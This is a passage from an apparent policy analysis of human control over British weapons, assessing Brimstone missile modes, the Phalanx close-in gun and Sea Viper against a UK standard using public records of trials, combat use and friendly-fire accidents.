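The same arithmetic explains why the RAF wanted a radar-only mode. A laser can mark only one target at a time, so a crew that had to mark each of twelve tanks for a full 44-second flight would spend almost nine minutes within reach of the column's air defences. Crews could shorten this by overlapping launches and marking only the last part of each flight, but they would still have to attack the tanks one after another. In radar-only mode the crew can release all the missiles and turn away. Mulholland quoted Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup as saying that early in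 his career it would have taken 21 Jaguar bombers to destroy one Soviet tank, while one aircraft with Brimstones could now destroy a dozen.

The RAF's alternative at the time, the BL755 cluster bomb, also did not let a person choose each tank. It scatters bomblets over an area without distinguishing one vehicle from another, and Brimstone grew out of the search for something better. A missile that rejects cars and buses puts fewer bystanders at risk than a cluster bomb, but more than a laser-guided missile that somebody steers until impact.

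### Tanks, cars and what a radar cannot measure

In 2006 Mulholland described the missile as highly effective against main battle tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air defence vehicles. Civilians almost never drive these vehicles, so a profile that separates tanks from cars also separates most military targets from most civilians, even though the radar measures nothing about the people inside.

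Brimstone's ability to tell targets from civilian vehicles depends on what it is set to find. Defense Media Network reported in 2012 that radar guidance alone had become unusable in Afghanistan because a school bus full of children returned much the same echo as a pickup full of insurgents. The RAF's statement that the missile rejects cars and buses can also be true, because a missile looking for tanks would reject both the bus and the pickup. Widening the profile to accept pickups might make it accept the bus as well. The seeker therefore works well against armour but much less well against an enemy who uses the same vehicles as civilians.

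The same problem arises at sea. Mulholland reported that trials had confirmed that the seeker could track Boghammar fast patrol boats, Boston Whalers and Zodiac inflatables. Anglers and harbour police also use Boston Whalers. In May 2013, according to CSIS, MBDA fired three Sea Spear missiles, a naval version of Brimstone, and hit three small attack craft, one of them moving. Such a salvo could save a ship from a swarm of speedboats, but if the target profile matches a hull that fishermen also use, only the choice of search area protects the fishermen. The verdict on radar-only mode against tanks therefore does not apply to boats.

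Even when the object is certainly a tank, the radar cannot detect some facts that matter in law. The crew may be surrendering, or friendly troops may have captured the tank and be driving it. The radar may also fail to distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier with the same hull, because a painted red cross does not change the shape it measures. Alabaster and Lewis quoted the military's wish to know a target's intent and commented drily that the sensors would now have to be "capable of mind-reading". They also asked, without answering, whether identification by a machine satisfies rules that require positive identification, and whether the operator or the software designer is responsible for a mistake.

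A person with a laser can miss these things too, especially on a small screen at night. But surrender is visible on a good camera picture, and an operator who sees it can move the laser spot off the target. In radar-only mode, nobody can act on a surrender that happens after the last look at the target.

The published trials measure how often the missile hits its target. In a 2005 evaluation, the RAF fired 22 missiles in all attack modes against stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. This is good evidence that the missile finds and hits tanks, but weak evidence of a precise hit rate, because a missile that missed one time in ten would still do at least this well in about a third of such trials. The evaluation gives no evidence about false targets, since Mulholland does not mention whether the range held any lorries or buses for the missiles to ignore. In a Tornado crew's 2016 trials of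 Brimstone 2, one of 11 firings missed. CSIS attributes the miss to the shot's very short range, which left the missile too little time to acquire its target.

### From Afghanistan to Ukraine

The RAF put the radar-only Brimstone into service in March 2005 but could not use it in Afghanistan. According to Marsh, the rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each attack until impact. In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a laser seeker, and MBDA converted 300 existing missiles. The new version first flew on operations over Iraq in December 2008, and a crew first fired it in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

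The Afghan rules were stricter than the standard the ministry published in 2022, which also accepts limits set before launch. But they applied to only one war. The converted missiles kept their radar, and a commander under other rules could fire them on radar alone.

In Libya, between March and September 2011, RAF crews fired more than 120 Brimstones at Colonel Gaddafi's forces, nearly always one at a time with laser guidance. On 24 May a single missile destroyed a coastal radar station at Brega and left the building next to it standing. On 2 July crews hit T-55 tanks sheltering in a narrow alley, and the Ministry of Defence reported no damage to the houses around them. CSIS gives a hit rate of more than 98 per cent for the campaign.

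On 15 September 2011, Tornados attacked armoured vehicles near Sebha, in southern Libya. Gaddafi's troops there were reportedly shelling civilians, and NATO had located a large concentration of their vehicles. The crews fired about two dozen missiles in a salvo, each guided by its own radar to a separate target. This was the first use of radar-only mode in combat. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the official summary, which Defense Media Network reproduces, added that the missiles had "most likely" destroyed or damaged others.

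Counts of the missiles fired range from 22 to 24, about three for every vehicle seen burning. The public record does not show what happened to the rest. Several missiles may have hit the same vehicle, some may have hit vehicles that did not catch fire, and others may have found no target and destroyed themselves. The campaign's 98 per cent hit rate does not resolve this, because it comes mostly from laser-guided shots. Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton told members of Parliament that the missile "did exactly what we expected", but that would also be true of a missile that found no tank and destroyed itself as programmed.

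CSIS notes that no collateral damage was reported at Sebha. This is some reassurance, but the RAF had no troops on the ground there to check. It is also unclear how recent the crews' information about the area was. In *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, the ministry wrote that "careful surveillance analysis" had preceded cruise missile strikes on buildings around Sebha. For the armoured vehicles, the summary states only that NATO had located them.

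British crews returned to laser guidance over Iraq and Syria. In November and December 2015 they fired 12 Brimstones at Islamic State targets in Iraq and nine in Syria. Unmanned Systems Technology reported in 2016 that the rules of engagement required crews to identify the target visually and lock on to it before launch. This ruled out a radar search, so an operator controlled each attack from target selection to impact.

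Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in the spring of 2022, and Ukrainian forces fired them from trucks because they had no suitable aircraft. By mid-May there were claims that the missiles had destroyed two Russian tanks. Britain added Brimstone 2 that November and promised nearly 100 more missiles in July 2024. MBDA had already tried a ground launch in Sweden in February 2019, when a Brimstone 3 found and tracked a stationary pickup truck, according to Janes.

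A truck crew several kilometres behind the front usually cannot see the target. Either a drone or a soldier farther forward marks it with a laser, or the missile finds it by radar, and public accounts of Ukrainian strikes do not make clear which method the crews use. The difference would be serious because both armies use the same types of Soviet-designed tank. A radar profile of a T-72 matches Russian and Ukrainian T-72s equally well, so a missile in radar-only mode would avoid hitting a Ukrainian one only if somebody had set its search to start beyond the Ukrainian lines. Ukrainian crews make these choices, whereas the UK standard applies to British forces.

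### The claim that Brimstones hunt without oversight

The usual source for the claim that Brimstones can hunt for targets without oversight is a front-page New York Times article by John Markoff, published on 12 November 2014. The article was about the trend towards autonomous weapons, and one of its examples was the "fire and forget" Brimstone, which Britain was using in Iraq. *Missile Systems and Human Control*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that campaigners handed copies of the article to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that week.

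The maker's documents support this for one mode. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017) lists "Fire-and-Forget simultaneous target engagement", and Airforce Technology's *Brimstone missile* describes this mode as needing no further input from the operator. The RAF's handbook called the missile "fully autonomous" in 2007, though what that means depends on the definition of autonomy. The claim is therefore accurate between launch and impact, and the manufacturer's description contradicts critics who called the article science fiction.

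The same datasheet also contradicts the claim as a general description. Two of the three modes depend on a person operating a laser, and MBDA advertised an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The 2023 version leaves that line out but still lists both laser modes, so the omission probably reflects marketing more than a change in the missile. Neither datasheet mentions search areas, start points or self-destruct distances. A reader with only MBDA's documents could easily conclude that the missile can search anywhere, but the RAF's material shows that people set the area before launch.

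The claim is most misleading about Iraq, where British crews were using the missile at the time. If the 2016 rules already applied in 2014, which is likely because it was the same operation, a person watched every Brimstone until it hit.

A person selects the target when Brimstone is guided by laser. At Sebha, people selected a concentration of vehicles, and the missiles selected the individual vehicles within it. The usual reply to Markoff, who had overstated the missiles' autonomy, therefore overstated human control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, regarded the missiles he had listed as precision-guided weapons because a person selects their targets.

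### The five questions, mode by mode

The table answers the five questions for a British aircraft attacking vehicles on land. "Unknown" means that the public record gives no answer.

| Question | With a laser | Radar-only |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target, and what did they know? | The person with the laser chose one object and was looking at it | Crew or planners chose a kind of vehicle in a place; their knowledge is as old as the last look |
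| What limits did people set? | The spot itself | Start, stop and self-destruct distances, a box, and a profile of armoured vehicles; the sizes used in combat are unknown |
| What does the machine decide after activation? | How to reach the spot; with radar added, which echo belongs to the marked vehicle | Whether an object counts as a target, which one to hit and when |
| Can a person stop it, and in how many seconds? | Yes, by moving the spot, until shortly before impact; unknown once the radar has taken over | No public evidence of any way to do so |
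| Who answers for the result? | The person with the laser, the crew and the commander who approved the attack | The crew, the planners and the commander, for a choice of vehicle that none of them made |

With laser guidance alone, Brimstone comfortably meets the UK standard, because a person looks at the object, chooses it and can change the missile's course during most of the flight. The operator could still mistake a wedding party for a convoy of fighters, but that would be a human error about a particular object. Adding the radar weakens this conclusion slightly, because for the last few seconds the missile has to keep track of which vehicle the person chose. A test on a crowded road with several similar vehicles would show how well it does so.

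In radar-only mode, the fourth answer is "no", so the limits have to be enough on their own. On a fair reading, they are enough when the enemy alone has armoured vehicles in the area, somebody has looked at the area and its surroundings within the last few minutes, and the search area is no longer than the column's movement requires. A crew that has confirmed all this has in effect accepted every vehicle the missile could hit. If any condition is not met, the missile can hit something nobody would have chosen. The first condition is not met on a mixed front line where both sides drive the same tanks, or in a fishing ground when the missile is searching for small boats.

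A serious objection to passing the mode, even under good conditions, is that tank crews can surrender in the last 44 seconds, when nobody can call the missile off. Anyone who thinks that every person under attack must have a chance to give up will reject such a weapon. But the same objection applies to an artillery shell, which takes a similar time to arrive and cannot be recalled either. Unlike a shell, the missile searches for its target, so it can hit a vehicle that was not there when the crew fired. The limits on the search area address that difference, and the standard is right to put so much weight on them.

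Sebha is the only British attack on which this can be tested, although it took place 11 years before the standard existed. On the public evidence, the attack probably met the standard, because the targets were armoured vehicles, which fit the profile, NATO had found them beforehand, and the region is thinly populated. It is not known how large the search areas were, how old the last picture was, or what happened to the missiles that nobody has matched to a burning vehicle. The fate of those missiles would be the most useful to learn, because any that hit something other than a tank would be among them. The ministry could settle the matter by publishing all three facts.

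## Phalanx: judging a gun that fires by itself once switched on

Phalanx stays on the ship it protects and fires short bursts at objects about to hit that ship, and the crew can switch it off. A Brimstone crew cannot influence its missile after launching it in radar-only mode. Phalanx's automatic mode is therefore easier to accept, although it automates more of the engagement. The gun can still harm people nearby. In 1989, rounds from an American Phalanx killed an officer on another American ship.

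### From radar echo to burst

Official British descriptions of the gun are short. In 2012, when 14 warships had it, the UK Ministry of Defence called it a "fully automatic, self-contained weapon system" that engages threats "under the operation of a trained Royal Navy Phalanx operator". Watts identifies the British model as Block 1B, reports that it can track up to six targets at once, and notes that British doctrine, since withdrawn, called it "automated". Most of the following account of how the gun works comes from American descriptions. It should work in much the same way on British ships, because the British and US navies both buy it from Raytheon. Each navy chooses its own settings and orders for use, and the British ones do not appear to be public.

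The mounting carries two radar antennas. One searches the surrounding sky and measures each object's bearing, distance, speed, heading and height. The computer discards any object moving away from the ship. It then checks whether each remaining object is heading for the ship or could still turn to hit it, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust both speed limits within the system's bounds. An object that passes these tests fits the target profile.

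That profile does not include nationality. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them to their own side by answering a coded radio challenge, but Phalanx does not use those answers. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship can therefore fit the profile as well as a missile does.

Once the computer has accepted a target, the mount turns, at about 115 degrees a second in the Block 1B version, and the second antenna takes over with a narrower, more precise beam. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a reference page on naval guns, the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600 metres. Those distances are for the 1988 Block 1 model, and other American accounts put the first shot nearer to 2 km.

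While the gun fires, its radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim until the two meet. The computer then assesses whether the target is destroyed and stops or continues firing. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact file, gives a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft and 3,000 against boats and other slower threats, which may explain why British official figures differ. At the higher rate, the 1,550-round magazine lasts about 21 seconds.

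In 1975 a Phalanx prototype on an old hulk destroyed every missile that the US Navy fired at it. In 1977 a later version distinguished small missile-like targets from nearby islands under heavy jamming. These are good tests of whether the gun finds missiles, but NavWeaps mentions no friendly aircraft in either trial, so they give little idea of how often the gun would fire at one.

### What the operator does in each mode

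American and British sources cover different parts of the operator's job, and only the automatic mode appears clearly in both.

| Setting | What the gun does | What the operator does | Origin of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Does not engage | Must change the setting before the gun can be used | American |
| Manual | Searches, judges the threat and signals that it recommends firing | Fires, or declines to | American |
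| Automatic | Everything from detection to ceasing fire | Switches the mode on; can override it and break off | British and American; the override is from American sources |
| Against boats and slow aircraft | Tracks the object by radar and infrared camera | Takes part in each engagement | American; British sources list the targets but not the procedure |

Phalanx needs a person's approval to fire in manual mode, but in automatic mode it is supervised only if somebody is watching the console and knows what to look for. According to NavWeaps, early mountings had a crew of three, while later ones may have a single sailor at a monitoring station.

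The procedure for firing at boats matters because boats carry people. In 2004 the US Navy described Block 1B as automatic against missiles and aircraft but as having a "man-in-the-loop" system for small fast surface craft, helicopters, small terrorist aircraft and surface mines. Its 2021 fact file still uses "automatically" only for missiles and high-speed aircraft. Forces News' *Phalanx Gatling gun* adds sea drones to the speedboats and jet skis that the Royal Navy lists as targets, but doesn't explain who approves firing at any of them. British crews probably follow the American practice, since they have the same gun and camera, and the ministry could confirm this without giving an enemy useful information.

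### How many seconds a missile leaves

In February 1991 an Iraqi Silkworm missile flew towards an American battleship at 605 knots (about 311 metres per second), according to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*. Dividing the NavWeaps distances by this speed gives the time a crew would have had. The table also includes two faster missiles, at twice and five times the speed of sound, and a jet at 340 knots, the speed of an aircraft that a Phalanx shot down by accident in 1996.

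| Approaching object | Speed | From 9,100 m to 3,600 m | From 3,600 m to the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet at 340 knots | 175 m/s | 31 s | 21 s |
| Silkworm | 311 m/s | 18 s | 12 s |
| Missile at twice the speed of sound | 680 m/s | 8 s | 5 s |
| Missile at five times the speed of sound | 1,700 m/s | 3 s | 2 s |

A person waiting for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on. Approving a burst takes much longer, because the operator has to notice the warning, look at the track, check that no friendly aircraft is on that bearing and then press the button. If approval took ten seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, an operator facing one Silkworm would have about eight seconds to spare. Two Silkworms arriving together would leave only nine seconds for each. A missile at twice the speed of sound would leave eight seconds, and one at five times the speed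 of sound would arrive before most people had finished reading the screen.

A sailor can therefore approve each shot against a single older missile, but not against fast missiles or several at once. The calculations also leave out a delay, because in manual mode the gun recommends firing only when its chance of a hit is best, at about 2 km on some American accounts. At that range, the Silkworm is 6.4 seconds from the ship. If the sailor takes four seconds to approve, it will be about 750 metres away when the gun first fires. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound would hit the ship within those four seconds.

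A target shot down too late can still damage the ship. In February 1983 the gun on USS Antrim shot down a target drone at close range, and the wreckage bounced off the sea, struck the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy's weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, describes such guns as created for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". That is fair, although checking the target takes up far more of the available time than a person's reflexes do.

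An alert operator has longer to stop the gun firing on a friendly aircraft by mistake than to approve a shot at a missile. In the same table, a friendly jet at 340 knots takes 31 seconds to fly from 9,100 to 3,600 metres. The operator has that long only if the radar detects the aircraft far away and the operator can identify it. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), crews can set the gun on a "hair trigger" that lets it fire two seconds after it detects a target.

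### The accidents of 1989, 1991 and 1996

In October 1989 USS El Paso was practising against a target drone in the Atlantic, about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Its Phalanx hit the drone, but still classed the falling wreck as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, another ship in the exercise, killing the ship's navigator and injuring a second sailor. Press coverage at the time does not seem to have reported whether the gun was in automatic mode, but its renewed fire at falling wreckage strongly suggests that it was.

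Nothing in the account suggests that the gun malfunctioned. The drone was still a fast object close to the ship, so it fell within the gun's rules. But the gun's profile did not account for what lay behind the target, where a person looking along the barrel would have seen the Iwo Jima.

The second accident took place during the Silkworm missile attack of 25 February 1991, while American and British warships were shelling an island that Iraq had occupied. According to GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account of such cases in the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, bundles of material that confuse radar-guided missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in "the automatic engagement mode", and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. Most had lost their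 force and only left dents, but one went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. A Sea Dart missile from the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the Silkworm.

The Pentagon's investigators wrote that "for some reason" the gun had "malfunctioned", which leaves the cause open. Drifting chaff should fail a test of minimum speed, so the computer may have had a fault. Or the chaff may have met every test for a moment just after launch, in which case the gun worked as designed in a situation nobody had planned for. Engineers can repair a fault, but the second explanation would call for an order not to use automatic mode while a neighbouring ship is launching chaff.

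Five years later, on 4 June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder instead of the target it was towing during exercises west of Hawaii. Both crew members ejected and survived. Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault, and said that the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the plane. By October a Japanese inquiry had blamed human error, The Virginian-Pilot reported in *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to notice the mistake.

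The newspaper did not report which mode the gun was in. If it was in manual, a person wrongly approved the shot. If the order put the gun into automatic, the error was in activating it. Either way, a human order started the attack while the aircraft was within the gun's range.

The time the officer had to get it right depended on the length of the tow cable, and accounts of that length differ widely. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports 2.5 miles according to American officials and about 100 metres according to a Japanese one, while Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives 5.5 to 6 km. At 340 knots, a 2.5-mile cable would have put the target 23 seconds behind the aircraft, long enough for the officer to wait for the aircraft to pass. A 100-metre cable would have put it about half a second behind, and nobody should have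 scheduled the shoot with so short a gap.

People have also died because a Phalanx was kept from firing. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, apparently by mistake. The crew had not expected an attack, and the ship's Phalanx was in standby. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors, far more than died in all the Phalanx accidents described here. Anyone proposing a rule that would make crews reluctant to switch on the automatic mode would have to consider that risk too.

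### Combat in the Red Sea and Iraq

On 30 January 2024 the Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, the first time the gun had stopped a Houthi missile. At the speed of a Silkworm missile, a mile is five or six seconds from impact. It is unclear from public accounts whether the gun fired in automatic mode, but a crew that paused to discuss the target at that distance would probably have lost its last good chance to stop the missile. The case is strong evidence that the gun is useful in the situation it was built for, but one interception cannot show how it would behave on a day with more traffic.

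The US Army wanted a land-based version to defend its bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar bombs, and the first two sets arrived in May 2005. A network of radars detects an incoming round and works out where it came from, strobe lights warn people to take cover, and the network then authorises a modified Phalanx to fire. The gun shoots explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, as Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* notes, because solid tungsten rounds that missed would land on the base or town below. NavWeaps lists a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 metres for one type of these rounds, so the gun must fire nearly four seconds before it can hit a target at that range.

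British forces reportedly also used the land version at Basra in southern Iraq, but it is not clear from public sources which tasks the gunners did and which were automated. Watts notes that the United States has told the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons which functions are automated in its own arrangement and what people do, and he suggests this explanation as a template. A similar account of the Basra guns would be especially useful because they defended a base on land, where friendly aircraft and local people would normally be closer than at sea.

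### Four limits and where each one fails

Phalanx in automatic mode has limits that Brimstone lacks. It covers a small area, it can operate for short periods, it is meant mainly for objects without people in them, and its crew is on site.

NavWeaps gives an effective range of 1,490 metres, but the rounds can travel 5,500 metres, so a stray round can land anywhere in an area nearly 14 times as large as the one in which the gun is effective. Missouri was two to three miles from the Jarrett, well outside the effective range but still within reach of the rounds. A ship alone in mid-ocean can ignore the area beyond the gun's effective range, but in a convoy, near a port or in a carrier group, checking for friendly forces only within 1.5 km is not enough.

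The idea that crews use automatic mode only for short periods is an assumption, with no British evidence for or against it. When the ministry ordered more guns in 2012, its team leader for the contract promised ship self-defence "24-hours-a-day", which means that the gun is always available but not necessarily always in automatic mode. But a missile threat can last for weeks, as it did in the Red Sea, and a captain who remembers the Stark has good reason to leave automatic mode on. The time limit is therefore weakest when the threat is greatest, and what the crew knew about friendly aircraft when they switched the mode on goes out of date with each take-off.

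A cruise missile has nobody on board, so shooting one down avoids the hardest question about civilians and surrender. However, the target profile covers only speed and direction, not whether anyone is inside. This problem is most serious on ships that launch and recover aircraft, because every aircraft that lands on one has to fly towards it. UK Defence Journal's *HMS Queen Elizabeth shoots down aerial target* describes three Phalanx guns on that aircraft carrier, and Navy Leaders' *Phalanx gun system receives £18m revamp to protect Royal Navy ships* lists the support ship Argus, which trains aviators, among those fitted with the gun. A minimum speed above normal landing speed would exclude most returning aircraft, but not a damaged jet that comes back fast and low.

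Human identification can fail too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that in December 2024 the cruiser mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down as it was coming in to land on a carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser used a long-range missile, not a Phalanx, but a Phalanx operator relies on the same kind of judgement when deciding whether to override the gun. Cameras added to Phalanx since the Yugiri accident help with identification if somebody looks at the picture before the gun fires.

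The crew's presence is the best of the four limits. Sailors on the ship share the danger, know their own aircraft's flying programme, and can turn the gun off within seconds of a warning. They know less about what nearby ships are doing, as the Jarrett's crew found when the Missouri launched its chaff. Being on board also does not make an operator attentive. The Patriot shootdowns and studies of supervisors give reason to doubt that a lone sailor on a long watch would notice an error in time.

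### The five questions

*Who chose the target, and what did that person know?* In automatic mode, nobody chose the particular object. Engineers defined the kind of object to attack years earlier, and the person who ordered automatic mode chose to attack anything of that kind that approached the ship from then on. That order is the human decision to judge. If a captain gives it after a missile warning, with a current picture of every aircraft and ship within 5.5 km, it is a real decision about a known situation. If standing orders require automatic mode whenever the threat reaches a certain level, whoever wrote those orders, perhaps months earlier and on land, made much of the decision.

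People set some of the gun's limits through its design, which determines its reach and general profile. The crew can also choose the speed limits and when to switch the mode on and off. None of the British values is public.

Once activated, Phalanx decides which objects are threats, in what order to engage them, when to open fire, how long to keep firing and whether the target has been destroyed.

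*Can a person stop it, and in how many seconds?* An operator can stop the gun with the override. On the figures above, the operator has up to about 18 seconds before the gun engages a missile like the Silkworm, and up to about 31 seconds for a jet at 340 knots. If something first fits the target profile at close range, such as falling wreckage or chaff from a nearby ship, the operator has almost no time. The accidents of 1989 and 1991 were both of this kind, so an override would probably not have prevented the first rounds.

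The captain answers for the result, along with whoever ordered the mode. The Japanese inquiry into the Yugiri incident faulted both the gunnery officer and the captain, which shows that a navy can name the people responsible. The American account of the Jarrett incident cites a malfunction and doesn't name anyone as responsible.

In manual mode, Phalanx meets the UK standard because a person decides on each burst, though with little time to think. In automatic mode, it meets the standard when the captain has switched it on against a particular threat, knows that no friendly ship or aircraft is within reach of the rounds, keeps an operator at the console and switches it off when the threat has passed. Under those conditions, the gun fires only at targets the captain would have wanted it to shoot at. Leaving it on for a whole watch while friendly aircraft come and go, with nobody checking the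 tracks, would not meet the standard, because the limits and supervision that the ministry's policy relies on would be missing.

A person who believes that every use of force needs a fresh human judgement will reject the automatic mode. Against a missile with no one on board, requiring that judgement protects little, and the Stark shows the harm it could do. The case for requiring it is much stronger against a crewed aircraft or a boat, and there the American practice of keeping a person involved in each engagement with boats and slow aircraft is the better rule. Fast crewed aircraft that the gun can engage by itself are harder to judge. An outsider would need the orders under which British captains switch to automatic while friendly aircraft are flying, and a log of how long they leave it on.

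## Sea Viper: what the ship's crew decides under missile and drone attack

Sea Viper is the main longer-range defence on a Type 45 destroyer, and the Phalanx guns fire only at what the longer-range defences have missed. Commander Pete Evans, who captained HMS Diamond in the Red Sea, has described firing with human approval, in which officers choose the targets and launch the missiles. The Royal Navy does not appear to have published whether Sea Viper can also fire without that approval.

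### From the radar picture to the missile

Two radars scan the air around the ship and can track hundreds of targets up to 250 miles away, according to the Royal Navy (2022). The Sampson radar is the spinning spiked ball at the top of the mast, and the long-range radar is the large black slab behind it.

The radars pass their tracks, which are running records of each object's position, height, speed and heading, to a command system. Naval News' *Sea Viper evolves to add ASBM capability* (2023) reports that an upgrade to this system's software will add "threat evaluation and weapon assignment" for ballistic missiles, which means estimating how dangerous each object is and matching missiles to the most dangerous ones. The existing software very probably does both for slower threats already. BAE Systems' *INTeACT Combat Management System* describes a version of this function that the company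 sells for warships and that a navy can configure, so the ranking depends partly on rules that people have entered. The rules on the Type 45 are secret.

The ship carries Aster 15 and longer-range Aster 30 missiles in 48 vertical tubes near the bow. An Aster weighs 450 kg and passes four times the speed of sound two and a half seconds after launch, according to the Royal Navy (2017). The ship's radar follows the target while the ship sends the missile corrections in flight. Near the end, the missile switches on its own radar and homes on what that radar detects. According to the UK government's *UK sends warship and drone-busting helicopters to the Eastern Mediterranean* (2026), the ship can fire eight missiles in under ten seconds and guide up to 16 at once.

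| Link | What the machine does | What people do | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radars find and follow objects | Watch the screens and report tracks | Official accounts |
| Rank | Software orders the tracks by danger | Judge whether a contact is a threat | The crew's part is official; the ranking is an inference, and its rules are secret |
| Choose | Software matches missiles to targets | An air warfare officer picks the target | The captain's description; how far officers lean on the software is unknown |
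| Launch | The missile leaves its tube | The officer gives the order | Official accounts |
| Guide | The ship sends corrections, then the missile homes by itself | Follow it on screens | Whether anyone can call the missile off is unknown |

Unlike a Brimstone crew in radar-only mode, the officer can identify the specific target before launch. The missile still has some autonomy in its last seconds. If a friendly helicopter were flying close to the drone, the Aster's radar might detect both, and no public source explains how the missile would stay on the drone.

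### Who gives the order

The Royal Navy's fullest account of a single firing is *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action in the Middle* (2024). On the night of 27 January 2024, Diamond's sensors detected a drone moving from land out over the Gulf of Aden. Able Seaman Shearer Rickerby tracked it, and the team in the operations room, where the crew directs the ship in combat, judged it a threat. The decision then "fell to Diamond's Air Warfare Officer", Lieutenant Commander Lee Funnell. The order to fire was for one numbered track. A broadcast warned sailors in the forward part of the ship, the missile launched, and seconds later Funnell and Rickerby watched it hit on their screens.

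So a person approved the use of force against one identified object. It's less clear how much Funnell could check for himself, because the navy does not say how far away the drone was, how much time passed between detection and launch, or what the software had recommended. The navy also has good reason to emphasise the sailors' role in a press release.

Evans described the same sequence for the whole deployment in Forces News' *Drone-killer HMS Diamond tweaked tactics to down waves of Houthi attacks*. The radar passes the track to the command system, and the air warfare officers and their team "choose which target to engage". Evans was not always beside them. According to a photograph caption in the Royal Navy's *Sailors in the line of fire in the Red Sea* (2024), he watched from the bridge as a Sea Viper missile intercepted an incoming attack.

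Navies call an arrangement like this "command by veto". The Australian Army Research Centre defines it as authority that a commander delegates within set limits to speed up decisions, and that the delegate uses in the commander's presence. A captain might let the air warfare officer fire at any drone heading for a merchant ship, and speak up only to stop a particular shot. Diamond's accounts fit the delegation, but they do not show whether Evans could follow each engagement closely enough to veto a shot. If he could, both he and the officer approving each missile had a chance to catch a mistake.

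Rules of engagement set the limits of the officer's authority, and the British ones for the Red Sea are secret. Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser who sits on the board of BAE Systems, described to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) a system in which people exercise almost all their control through such rules. They would set the rules and determine when to use a system, and "once engaged, the systems will be autonomous". He was talking about autonomous weapons in general, whereas on Diamond an officer applied the rules and decided whether to fire. In a situation the rules did not foresee, an officer can hesitate over a track that fits the rule but looks wrong, while software applying the same rule will fire.

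None of the navy's published accounts of Diamond's engagements mentions an automatic mode. Such modes are common in modern air defence systems, and Sea Viper's software and launch rate would suit one. The system can launch eight missiles in ten seconds, too quickly for anyone to consider each target in turn. This does not prove that an automatic mode exists, because an officer could consider all eight targets beforehand and launch the missiles together. It is reasonable to assume that Sea Viper probably has an automatic mode, and that nobody outside the navy knows when a captain may use it.

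### HMS Diamond's engagements, December 2023 to April 2024

Diamond first engaged a target one day after she left the Suez Canal. Naval News' *Several New Major Incidents in the Red Sea* (2023) quotes Grant Shapps, then defence secretary, announcing on 16 December 2023 that she had shot down a suspected attack drone overnight with one Sea Viper missile. It was the first aerial target the Royal Navy had shot down in combat since the 1991 Gulf War, according to VOA.

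The large raid followed on 9 January 2024. US Central Command counted 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and one anti-ship ballistic missile, Warships IFR reported. Diamond, three American destroyers and jets from the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower shot them all down, with Diamond destroying seven of the drones. However, a Royal Navy (2024) article about its aviators dated the raid to 8 January and put Diamond's share at seven of 16, and Evans later spoke of "30 or 40" drones in the air. The American count of 18 appears most often.

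Sea Viper shot down six of the seven, and a sailor shot down the other with a 30mm gun operated from the operations room, according to the BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*. That drone was passing down the side of the destroyer towards a merchant ship. Able Seaman M. Winton picked it out in the dark and aimed by hand, "unaided by targeting technology", the Royal Navy wrote. Winton therefore did what Sea Viper's radars and software do for its missiles. The shot also shows that at least one drone got close despite the missiles.

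Funnell's drone on 27 January brought the total to nine. Diamond then left for supplies and maintenance in Gibraltar and returned in March. At about 11:51 local time on 24 April, she shot down a ballistic missile over the Gulf of Aden. Janes reported that US Central Command thought the missile was probably aimed at the merchant ship Yorktown, which had 22 people on board. According to the Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond returns to Portsmouth after historic front-line mission* (2024), no British ship or aircraft had ever engaged such a fast target.

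The missiles that Diamond let pass are as useful for judging human involvement as those she hit. Before the April engagement, BBC journalists watched the crew respond to a ballistic missile launch at 20:35, the first of four that night. The alarm sounded, the team followed the missile's path, and the alert went from red to yellow to white. Two days later, at 03:20, the same happened with another missile, which fell into the sea out of range. The crew fired at none of the five. This is good evidence that an alarm does not lead straight to the ship firing, but weaker evidence of independent human judgement, because only a computer can work out from radar data where such a missile will land, and a well-written automatic rule might also have held fire.

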